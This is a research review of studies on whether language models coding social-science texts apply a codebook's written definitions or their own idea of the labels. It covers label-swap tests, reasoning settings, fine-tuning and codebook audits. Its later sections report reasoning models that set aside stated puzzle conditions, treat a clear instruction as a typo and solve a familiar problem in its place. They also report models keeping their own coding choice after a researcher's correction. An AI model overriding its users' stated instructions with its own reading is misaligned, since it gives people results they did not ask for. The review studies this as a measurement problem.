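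The models lost points mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. On the seven easier tasks, the models matched a given student 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. The revised codebook that brought the students and most of the recent models closer together asks coders to classify advice to American leaders during Cold War crises as mainly about the adversary's politics or mainly about military matters. Under its rules, a text that focuses on politics counts as political even if it mentions military causes, and sample texts illustrate both codes. Coders have to judge what a text is mainly about to follow that rule, so the closer agreement suggests that the models used their judgement to apply it.

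Ambiguity that people share cannot explain every disagreement between models. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models looked for six kinds of synchrony, such as singing or dancing together, in descriptions of rituals. The average kappa was 0.23 between pairs of models and 0.57 between the human coders. For synchronous singing, the humans agreed almost perfectly, at 0.92, while the models reached about 0.27 with one another. The models were evidently not all applying the same idea of synchronous singing. This is compatible with reinterpretation, but would support that explanation only if the better reasoners had strayed further from the codebook.

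Haman's benchmark gives a clearer comparison within one model family. On his 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash matched 97.2% of the reference labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash 99.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%, and a later preview of 2.5 Flash 99.8%. The cheaper Flash Lite line also rose, from 98.0% for 2.0 to 99.4% for the later preview of 2.5, although the first 2.5 release lost accuracy on sarcastic posts. Later Gemini models may have had a slight advantage because Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the panel that set the reference labels. The panel's unanimity rule also excluded the borderline cases where a new model's labels are most likely to differ from an older one's.

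At least one reasoning model gives less consistent answers on borderline texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, seven open models coded every text ten times with the randomness setting at 1. GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model of the seven, changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts the students disagreed on and 11% of the rest. For Gemma 3-27B, the figures were 2% and 1%. But Llama 3.1-8B, which doesn't reason before answering, changed its answer on 31% and 13%, so reasoning is not the only thing that makes answers vary between runs.

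### Reasoning with and without the definitions

All these comparisons change the model, which changes much more than reasoning. A more precise test switches reasoning on and off in the same model and varies how much of the codebook the prompt includes. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, ran this test on GPT 5.4 and three other models, using messages that participants in economics experiments had written to one another.

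One task was to decide whether a player had made a promise. It had 1,494 cases, with messages from a game in which players choose how much money to put into a common pot. The other two tasks were to judge how many steps of strategic thinking a message showed. In the theory behind these codes, a level-0 player chooses without considering what others will do, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. One of these tasks used 493 messages from a voting game, with levels from 0 to 3, and the other used 851 messages from coordination games, with levels from 0 to 5. The reference labels were those that two human coders had agreed on.

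The minimal prompt described the codes in a single sentence. The full prompt contained the codebook's definitions and boundary rules, an account of the experiment and, for the strategic tasks, the theory. Neither included worked examples. These are the results for GPT 5.4, with reasoning either off or set to high:

| Prompt and reasoning | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
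| Minimal, off | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Minimal, high | 82.7% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| Full codebook, off | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook, high | 73.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

With the minimal prompt, reasoning changed accuracy by +9.5, −11.5 and +19.7 points, and all three changes were significant (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). With the full codebook, the changes were −1.2, +1.2 and 0.0 points, and none was significant.

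The drop on the voting game is a net loss of about 57 correctly coded messages out of 493. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute it to the model's attempt to reason without adequate instructions. Suppose a player writes, "The others will just vote at random, so I'll pick whatever pays best against that." This is level 1, because the player is responding to people who aren't thinking strategically. A model given only the numbers 0 to 3 might count predicting the others as one step and responding to them as a second, and answer 2. If it counts this way every time, it will get every such message wrong, whereas a model that answers from a loose impression will get some of them right.

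On this account, reasoning makes the model more consistent, which helps if it has guessed the researchers' scale correctly and hurts if it hasn't. The large gain on the coordination games, under an equally sparse prompt, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In both cases, the model had no definition to overrule and had to supply its own.

The explanation under test predicts that reasoning would lower GPT 5.4's score when it had the full codebook, because the model could have reinterpreted the detailed rules. Reasoning made no measurable difference to the score. It may have produced equal numbers of new errors and new correct answers, but the score did not fall as predicted. No step up in reasoning effort, from low to extra-high, improved the score significantly.

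On the promises task with reasoning on, adding the full codebook lowered GPT 5.4's agreement with the human coders from 82.7% to 73.0%. With the definition in the prompt, the model scored about the same whether it reasoned or not, so the definition itself seems to have caused the loss. Perhaps the human coders relied more on common sense than on the written criteria, as in the council letters case, where the coders forget their own exclusion rule. Or perhaps the criteria are hard to apply without examples. When Çelebi and Penczynski added the codebook's 21 worked examples, accuracy without reasoning rose to 88.2%. Determining whether a model is using the definition or the meaning it already associates with the label requires a test where the two conflict, such as label swapping.

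The weaker models benefited from reasoning even with the full codebook. On promises, reasoning added 6.5 points for GPT 5.4-nano, 8.4 for Qwen 3.5 397B and 9.4 for Qwen 3.5 9B. Qwen 3.5 9B also gained 10.5 points on the voting game, though gains on the strategic tasks disappeared once the prompt included examples. In this experiment, reasoning over a complete codebook either helped or did nothing. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that their setting is favourable, because their codebooks are unusually thorough and their messages come from a narrow range of situations. Many codebooks in the social sciences are closer to their minimal prompt, and with those, reasoning could help or hurt.

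Telling a model to reason helps much less than giving it explicit rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested 64 combinations of prompt components on its seven open models. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a cue to think step by step raised it by about 0.006. The cue may have had little chance to work, because the revised codebooks also tell the model to answer only yes or no, which leaves an ordinary model no place to write out its steps.

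*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) reports a much larger effect when ChatGPT assigned legal summaries to policy topics. Accuracy was 0.50 with a bare prompt, 0.54 with examples and 0.55 with definitions, but 0.77 when the model reasoned step by step in a conversation with the researchers. Some of the gain may have come from the researchers, who could correct the model as it went. Without enough steering, the models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, favoured broad topics and used "Law and Crime" more often than the human coders did. Sometimes a model kept its choice after a correction until a researcher pointed to evidence in the summary for the other topic. This is the closest example here of a model insisting on its own reading, although accuracy was highest in the condition where the model reasoned most.

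### GPT versions on the economists' codebooks

Çelebi and Penczynski also compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT 5.4 on identical items, using the full codebook and its examples. Each version agreed closely with the one before it (alpha of 0.89 to 0.91 on promises and 0.84 to 0.88 on the voting game). The two human coders had reached only 0.48 on promises before they resolved their differences. GPT 5.4 was more accurate than GPT-4o, but the comparison used reasoning for every model that supported it, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the other changes between versions.

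In *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2025) ran largely the same codebooks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newer model scored higher on every task under every prompt. When they removed the detailed criteria for promises, GPT-4's score fell and GPT-3.5's rose, so long written rules seemed to confuse the older model.

The two studies nevertheless appear to show a serious regression on the voting game. GPT-4 reached 91% in the earlier study, with examples in the prompt and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT 5.4 reached 84.0% in the later one with examples and no reasoning, and switching reasoning on made no significant difference. With 493 messages, a seven-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. But the earlier prompt had 19 worked examples and the later one 13, and the rest of the prompt had changed too, so the two models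 were not given the same task. Running the earlier prompt, from 2025, on GPT 5.4 would show whether the newer model does worse.

### A software company's field notes

The most direct report that less reasoning gives better coding comes from a company's tests of its own product. Causal Map makes software that finds causal claims in interviews and documents, such as "the training improved my confidence". Its *Coding texts with LLMs* (2026) describes about 34 experiments with nine models, run over one week in July 2026. The company rejected the use of a reference standard because, it argued, two competent people would extract different but equally valid lists of claims. Instead, a person judged samples of the output. The company also used a language model as a judge, but its scores were about 20 points too generous and it agreed with the person on only 63% of items.

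When the company turned Gemini's thinking down to minimal, the model found more valid claims and the cost fell by two thirds. Most of the new errors were claims that reversed cause and effect. This would be expected if thinking had led the model to reject claims it should have kept. However, unlike in coding a fixed list of items, the model also decides how many items to return in this task. When it thought for longer, it may have stopped searching sooner but read the instructions the same way.

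Whether a newer version looks better or worse can also depend on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found many claims, but 17% of those it returned were wrong. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was precise but found only about a third as many. It therefore did much worse on the share of real content found, but better on the share of returned claims that were correct. Causal Map made the newer model its default.

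Two models once behaved very differently on the same prompt because the prompt contradicted itself. A new section allowed the model to return restatements of a claim, an older section still banned them, and each model followed a different section. The company had nearly concluded that each model needed its own prompt. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 warns about such contradictions, which can easily be mistaken for a difference in how well two models follow rules.

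Most of the results that made a model look bad were caused by Causal Map's own software, which dropped requests when a service was busy, accepted answers that had been cut off, and rejected correct answers because of their formatting. One customer received 2 claims from a transcript that should have yielded 40. Results also varied between runs. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the same prompt on the same text found 4, 1, 0 and 0 instances of one rare kind of claim. Causal Map now advises ignoring any gap of less than about ten points between single runs. It doesn't report how many more valid claims Gemini found with less thinking, so readers can't check that result against the threshold.

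## Tests of whether models apply the written definition or their own idea of a label

The labels in a codebook are usually ordinary words, and their definitions usually stay close to the everyday meanings. A model could therefore ignore the council codebook's definitions, sort the letters by what "complaint" and "request" ordinarily mean, and still get most of them right. It would lose points only on letters like the one about the broken paving, where the written rule differs from the everyday meaning. If such letters make up 5% of the sample, a model that never uses the rules can still score 95%.

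In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a case where the definitions made no measurable difference to the score. They had two open models code about 1,000 news reports of American protests, once with only a list of labels and once with the full codebook. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (of the items the model gave a code, the share that belong to it) and recall (of the items that belong to a code, the share the model found):

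F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each code, giving common codes more weight. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was 0.665 with the labels alone and 0.658 with the codebook, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.664 with the labels alone and 0.652 with the codebook. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, where the codes depend partly on who attacked whom, the codebook raised both models' scores by about 0.1. This shows that the models used something in the codebook, but it doesn't show that they would follow a definition that contradicted a label's usual meaning.

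### Separating the name from the definition

To find out, researchers have to make the name and the definition disagree. Suppose the council researchers drop their exclusion rule, add a third code, and then move each definition to a different label:

| Label | Original definition | Definition after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| COMPLAINT | The letter reports a fault in a council service. | The letter asks the council for information or action. |
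| REQUEST | The letter asks the council for information or action. | The letter praises a council service or employee. |
| THANKS | The letter praises a council service or employee. | The letter reports a fault in a council service. |

A resident writes, "The bins in Mill Lane have not been emptied for three weeks." Under the swapped codebook, the correct code is THANKS, because that label now has the definition about faults. A model that uses the everyday meaning of the labels will answer COMPLAINT. A model that answers REQUEST has followed neither the written definition nor the everyday meaning, and the swap has probably just confused it.

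A gentler test replaces the labels with meaningless names such as LABEL_1, which neither hint at the definitions nor contradict them. A model that does well with meaningless names and badly with swapped labels can evidently use the definitions, but follows the familiar word when the two conflict. Researchers can also reverse the order in which the codebook lists the labels and definitions, without changing either. The letter about the bins should still be coded as a COMPLAINT.

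The swap test can't show whether a model reinterpreted a definition or ignored it, because both lead to the same label. A codebook that defines THANKS as reporting a fault looks like it contains a typing mistake. A model that answers COMPLAINT may have ignored the definition, or it may have reinterpreted it after inferring that the researchers couldn't have meant it.

### The original tests

Halterman and Keith (2024) introduced these tests for political science codebooks in *Codebook LLMs*, a preprint later published in *Political Analysis*. They worried that research projects give the same word different meanings. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest code. A model that relied on its own idea of a protest would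 count the same events for both projects.

Halterman and Keith tested four open models on the 12-code codebook for political violence in Pakistan. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Three of the models could reliably return a valid label and match a definition or example copied from the codebook to its code. The fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that they dropped it. All four changed some of their answers when the codebook listed its codes in a different order.

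Another test added an arbitrary exclusion rule to a code: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant." Halterman and Keith also added "And we also support elephants" to some of the texts. To pass, a model had to drop the label when both the rule and the elephants were present, and keep it in the other three combinations. Like the council's rule about questions, the elephant rule has no stated reason in the codebook. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did poorly on this test, and both also lost accuracy when the labels had meaningless or swapped names.

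Mistral-7B made some crude errors. It put a sentence in favour of more education funding under WELFARE_POSITIVE, although the entry for that code excludes education. It labelled one article RALLY when the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence but the event fitted the definition of DEMONSTRATION. When the prompt contained only the labels and their short definitions, removing the definitions raised the model's score on the Pakistan reports. None of this looks like the result of reasoning too well, because better reasoning ought to make a model less likely to pick a label just because the same word occurs in the text.

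### A fuller codebook and a reversed one

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt et al., 2026) uses a codebook whose definitions often depart from what a key word suggests. Given a news text and two actors, the model must choose which of 15 codes describes what the first did to the second. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the code is THREATEN. If he carries it out, the code is PROTEST, and if he ends it after negotiations, the code is YIELD. A model that gives every mention of "hunger strike" the same code will get at least two of these three cases wrong.

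Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters coded 1,033 such examples. Their average macro-F1 was 0.457 with only the label names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with a full codebook that included examples and rules for hard cases. When He and colleagues reduced the 15 codes to a choice between cooperation and conflict, the models scored 0.893 with the names alone, and the full codebook added only 0.021. Broad categories are therefore a poor test of whether a model uses written definitions.

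They then altered the codebook and ran the models again on 312 examples. The table gives averages over the four models:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy, original codebook | Answers changed by reversing the order | F1, meaningless names | F1, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples, no full definitions | 45.4% | 35.4% | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Short definitions | 61.2% | 25.5% | 0.566 | 0.105 |
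| Full codebook | 61.9% | 21.2% | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Full codebook, step-by-step reasoning | 64.2% | 25.6% | 0.625 | 0.152 |

Reversing the order of the full codebook changed about 66 of each model's 312 answers on average, but accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%, a net difference of two answers. Comparing only total scores would therefore hide the effect of order. If a researcher tidies a codebook while also switching to a newer model, the tidying may account for some of the items that the new model newly gets right or wrong.

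When the labels had meaningless names, the models still did fairly well as long as they had the definitions, so they were able to use definitions. When the names were swapped between definitions, the models nearly always gave an answer that the definitions did not support. For example, one model coded a North Korean threat to shell a Christmas tree as THREATEN, even though the label for the threat definition was now AID.

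The swapped scores exaggerate the problem, though. He and colleagues changed the label on each codebook entry but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt. After the swap, MOBILIZE had the definition of a protest, but the opening instruction was still to code a protest making a request as PROTEST. A model that followed this instruction would have lost the point for obeying a written rule. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of this contradiction.

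The step-by-step results are the most direct test of the explanation. If reasoning encouraged models to replace the written definition with their own idea of a label, reasoning step by step should have lowered the scores with meaningless and swapped names, but both scores were higher. However, the same instruction lowered macro-F1 on all 1,033 examples from 0.633 to 0.477, and the researchers give no margins of error for the altered codebooks. The models were also small ones that had been asked to reason, not reasoning models. The results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that reasoning encourages models to replace the written definition.

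### Where the answers go after a swap

A low score after a swap shows only that a model didn't follow the moved definitions. Mishra and colleagues recorded what it did instead. They moved every definition to a different label, in ten different arrangements, and had Mistral-7B code 1,000 texts from each of Halterman and Keith's three collections:

| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
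|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

The protest codebook has eight codes, so picking one at random would match the moved definition 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral-7B did. On these texts the model mostly kept the original labels, perhaps because names like "rally" and "march" are clear without a definition. On the Pakistan reports, two thirds of its answers matched neither the moved definition nor the original label. The swap mainly disrupted the coding there, so it would be wrong to count all those answers as the model applying its own idea of the labels.

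Halterman and Keith recommended fine-tuning for models that coded badly. They trained Mistral-7B on about 21,000 human-coded reports from Pakistan, with the codebook in every prompt, and its weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. They hoped this kind of training would make a model better at following a codebook as well as predicting labels.

Mishra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three collections and repeating the swaps. Fine-tuning raised scores under the original codebook in all six combinations of model and collection. It also made the models keep the original label more often after a swap in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. On the protest reports, both models followed the moved definition less often, by 3 to 4 points. Llama followed it 2 points more often on the manifestos, and the other three cases showed no reliable change. Fine-tuning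 for accuracy therefore didn't reliably raise adherence. The models had learned to reproduce the human coders' past labels, which is useful only while the codebook stays the same.

Whether larger or newer models adhere better is less clear. Mishra and colleagues also ran one arrangement on 200 texts per collection with Llama-3-8B and with Llama-3.3-70B, which is both newer and almost nine times as large:

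| Texts | Moved definition, 8B | Moved definition, 70B | Original label, 8B | Original label, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 28.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 18.0% | 24.5% | 32.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 7.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 49.5% |

The stronger model kept the original label more often on all three collections, as one would expect if better models rely more on their own idea of a label. It also gave fewer answers that matched neither mapping, so part of the increase may reflect better coding. It followed the definitions more often on one collection and less often on the other two, but only the gap on the manifesto collection is clearly too large to be due to chance.

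The larger model did better on a milder swap. When Mishra and colleagues exchanged only the definitions of PROTEST and RALLY, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the protest reports fell from 0.658 to 0.349, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.652 to 0.470. Exchanging ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM on the Pakistan reports lowered the score by 0.30 for Mistral-7B and 0.14 for Llama-3.3-70B. Perhaps exchanging two definitions looks like a researcher's choice, while rearranging all of them looks like an accident. Mishra and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and they didn't include a reasoning model or any of the leading commercial ones. The studies by He and by Halterman and Keith also left out such models, so these tests don't show whether better reasoning makes models follow definitions less closely.

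### Examples can outweigh definitions

The models could apply unfamiliar meanings of labels when the prompt included examples labelled that way. Mishra and colleagues added human-coded examples to the prompt, choosing those most similar to the text being coded. When every definition had moved but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B's F1 against the moved definitions was at most 0.025. Relabelling the same examples to match the moved definitions raised it to between 0.485 and 0.704. A team that redefines a code but leaves the old examples in its prompt will probably still get results that follow the old definition.

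Adding examples to a codebook can also raise accuracy without the model using the definitions any better. When Mishra and colleagues added 20 similar examples, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistan reports rose from 0.548 to 0.774. They then removed the language model and gave each report the most common label among its 20 examples, which scored 0.760.

### Code names in medical interviews

*When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models substitute their own idea of a code. Experts had used 12 codes to label what medical students said while questioning a simulated patient. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, coded the same material without training on it. The paper concludes that the models "relied on their own interpretation of code names" instead of keeping to the definitions.

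Their evidence is less direct than a swap. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to judge 500 remarks against each code separately, 6,000 yes-or-no decisions in total, and looked at which codes the models confused. The models often assigned broader codes, for routine questions or symptom details, to questions that test a hypothesis about the cause of an illness, such as whether the pain gets worse on the stairs. On the main task, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.75 for routine questions but only 0.15 for these hypothesis-testing questions.

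This could have happened because GPT-4o ignored the definitions or because the codes overlapped. Li and colleagues found that the codes did overlap. Example questions from different codes averaged 0.857 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 means identical. Results from a second codebook support their conclusion better, because agreement was still modest on four codes with clearly different meanings. But the researchers didn't change the codes' names, so they couldn't show that the names caused the errors.

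Small models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the experts' labels did much better than GPT-4o on the common codes. One of them, BERT, had kappas of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 for GPT-4o. Given the fine-tuning results above, these scores do not prove that BERT applied the definitions.

### When the codebook is at fault

All these tests measure whether the model follows the codebook, on the assumption that the codebook is sound. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, argue that the codebook is often the problem. Human coders get training, discuss hard cases and settle on unwritten conventions, while a model has only the document. One codebook they examined sorts politicians' statements after European Union summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. Its original coders reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.78 after several rounds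 of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A clearer codebook also brought people and most recent models into closer agreement in the 13-model comparison.

Tai and Li propose an audit to find such faults. They run a model on a set of human-coded texts and find the codes it handles worst and the codes it confuses them with. A person then reads five to ten texts for each common error and decides on the cause. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model is at fault. If the rule supports the model's label, or if near-identical texts have different human labels, the reference labels are at fault. If the rule is incomplete or contradicts itself, the codebook needs rewriting. Some disagreements fit none of these categories because settling them would require a new decision about what the study measures. After rewriting the faulty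 entries, Tai and Li test the new codebook on texts they haven't used.

They applied this to the Pakistan codebook with Llama-3.3-70B. The model did worst on OTHER, with an F1 of 0.404, and most often mislabeled these reports as ASSASSINATION. The definition of ASSASSINATION requires that somebody deliberately targeted the victim. But according to a later sentence in the same entry, the label applies whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence", even if nothing is known about why the person died.

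Of 50 reports with the reference label OTHER, Llama coded 15 as ASSASSINATION. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, coded nine as ASSASSINATION, all of them among Llama's 15. A random nine of the 50 would include only about three of Llama's 15. The two models come from different companies, so the likely cause of their common errors is something they shared, such as the codebook, the texts or the reference labels.

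Overlap alone can't identify the cause, since both models might have the same everyday idea of an assassination. The faulty sentence in the codebook makes that less likely here. It told coders to label an unexplained body by the roadside an assassination, which few people would otherwise do. When the models did so, they were following the written rule over the ordinary meaning of the label, which is the opposite of the explanation being tested. They lost points because the human coders hadn't followed the rule.

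Tai and Li rewrote two entries. The new ASSASSINATION entry covers a body with signs of violence only when the report shows that somebody singled the victim out. OTHER had been little more than a home for whatever didn't fit elsewhere, so they gave it conditions of its own. On 1,045 new reports, Llama's F1 changed as follows:

| Code | Original codebook | Rewritten codebook |
|---|---|---|
| OTHER | 0.429 | 0.535 |
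| RIOT (entry unchanged) | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| ASSASSINATION | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Average of all 12 codes | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The gains for OTHER and RIOT were larger than chance would explain, but the gain for ASSASSINATION may be due to chance. Gemma also improved on OTHER and RIOT, even though Tai and Li based the new wording on Llama's errors. The average barely changed, so these two entries account for only a small part of the models' errors on this codebook.

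Replacing the labels with meaningless names helped identify weak definitions in the codebook. On the texts used for the diagnosis, hiding the name OTHER cut Llama's F1 for that code from 0.404 to 0.235 under the original codebook, because the name conveyed meaning that the definition left out. With the name still hidden, the rewritten codebook raised F1 to 0.416. A drop in F1 when names are hidden can therefore indicate a poor definition as well as a model that makes too little use of definitions.

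Other errors did not call for changes to the codebook. Llama coded six reports of security forces attacking hideouts or houses as attacks on armed groups. The reference labels classified three of these as attacks on civilians, though no difference in the texts explained why. Changing the codebook to match such labels would have made its rules inconsistent too.

Fine-tuning didn't fix the fault in the codebook either. On the reports used for the diagnosis, Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a higher overall score (weighted F1 of 0.784) than Llama with the rewritten codebook (0.748). But it correctly labelled only 16% of the OTHER reports, compared with 62% for Llama.

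Two rules in the codebook on political credit conflicted. One treated statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while the other allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. A minister's statement that Europe should adopt her government's plan could fall under either. Tai and Li added a rule that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. This raised Llama's F1 for shared credit from 0.589 to 0.653 on new statements but had no measurable effect on Gemma's.

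Gemma had the most trouble with statements that credited both the speaker's government and the EU, which it tended to label as claims of sole credit. Tai and Li wrote a further clarification for these statements. It raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, and Llama's average over the four codes fell by 0.035. The effects differed because the codebook had never said how to treat joint credit, and each model had handled it differently.

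The better scores show that a model can now reproduce the human labels more closely, but not that it measures the concept better. Tai and Li didn't have people apply the old and new wording, and they recommend checking each revision on the model that will do the coding. If a researcher refines a codebook by studying one model version's mistakes, the next version could score lower for the same reason Llama did, even if it follows written rules just as well.

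## Reasoning models that change the conditions of a puzzle

Reasoning models sometimes write in their thinking that they are setting a stated condition aside. This can show whether a model ignored a definition or reinterpreted it, which label swaps can't show. The clearest examples come from mathematics problems and puzzles, so they support the second link of the chain more directly than they support any claim about codebooks.

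### Familiar problems with one condition altered

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed a condition in well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one famous puzzle, every pair of rabbits old enough to breed produces another pair each month, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is never more than one pair. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic exercise of moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typing error and proceeded as if the puzzle were a Tower of Hanoi problem.

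The full set has 80 puzzles, which are variations on ten ideas, and 84 mathematics problems. To make the mathematics problems, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose five altered versions of each of 220 existing ones. They used o4-mini to discard versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest. They then ran each problem 16 times on several pairs of models. Four of the models could answer with reasoning on or off. The table gives their accuracy on the puzzles and on the 34 problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

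| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | Altered AIME, off | Altered AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Reasoning sharply lowered the scores of both Qwen models, and it lowered Claude's score on the puzzles. The other differences are within the margins of error, and Gemini's puzzle score hardly changed.

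A model could also fail these problems because it never noticed the altered condition. To check for this, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether any of it resembled the correct solution. Qwen3-32B started on the right track more often with reasoning on, passing this check in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles, compared with 84% with reasoning off. It still ended with far fewer correct answers. Among the attempts that passed the check, its accuracy was 38% with reasoning and 74% without.

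Jang and colleagues also calculated the share of reasoning paragraphs that were closer to the solution of the original problem than to the solution of the altered one. Below about 40%, this share had little effect on accuracy, but above that level accuracy fell sharply. In wrong answers, the familiar solution took up more of the text as the reasoning went on.

They describe several ways this happens. A model may reinterpret the question, either by considering so many readings that it abandons the plain one or by assuming that the text contains a typing or translation error. It may also attend to only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part, which looks more like ordinary carelessness.

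More reasoning did not always lower scores on altered problems. In the main comparison, o4-mini got 26.5% on the 50 altered problems from MATH500, another mathematics test, while ChatGPT-4o, which does not reason first, got 38.0%. But o4-mini's score is identical to the one Jang and colleagues report for its lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting it got 38.5%, about the same as ChatGPT-4o. When they cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short by forcing it to answer after 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original AIME problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

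Some of the reference answers are also wrong. One problem asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using each digit from 1 to 9 once, with the first six digits forming a consecutive run. The key gives 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 1/84, which is smaller. These are two of only six mathematics problems that the paper prints in full. Since a better reasoner is more likely to find the true answer and lose the point, wrong keys could explain part of the gap on the mathematics problems. The puzzles have much simpler answers, so wrong keys are less likely to have affected their results.

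### One problem worked through

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, tested three small reasoning models on some of the same problems and published parts of the models' reasoning. One problem defines a_n, for each positive whole number n, as the smallest positive multiple of 23 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. It asks how many values of n up to 1,000 satisfy a_n = a_(n+1).

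The first four multiples of 23 are 23, 46, 69 and 92, and they leave remainders of 2, 4, 6 and 1 when divided by 7. So a_n is 92 for every n, each term equals the next, and the answer is 1,000. In the original competition problem, the divisor is 2^n, which changes with n and makes the problem much harder.

A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 copied the condition correctly. It then objected that the problem seemed too straightforward, and decided that a divisor that varied with n would make more sense:

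| | Divisor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the problem | 7 | 1,000 |
| Substituted by the model | Changes with n | 902 |

The model used 9,067 tokens to reach the wrong answer, 902. In its written reasoning, it replaces the stated condition with a different one. As with GPT-3.5's explanations of its codes, this text may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, but 902 fits the substituted condition and not the stated one.

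A model can also answer wrongly because it assumes a question is harder than it looks, even when the question isn't an altered version of a famous problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a prompt that says "You have a board game and a video game", adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks the model to calculate how many games there are. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once but took the percentages and the word "calculate" as signs that the question required more. It multiplied 13, from a 13% probability, by 2 and answered 26.

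### Redefined symbols, from 2022 to 2026

Language models put familiar meanings ahead of stated ones even before reasoning models existed. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Of 99 entries, 11 won prizes. One winner, Redefine, includes a prompt that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. People who checked a sample of the task always agreed with the reference answers. But in every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families the largest did no better than guessing.

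In Resisting Correction, another winning task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often. The trend was stronger in two model families that were trained further to be helpful or to follow instructions better. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned stronger expectations about text and therefore rely less on the prompt.

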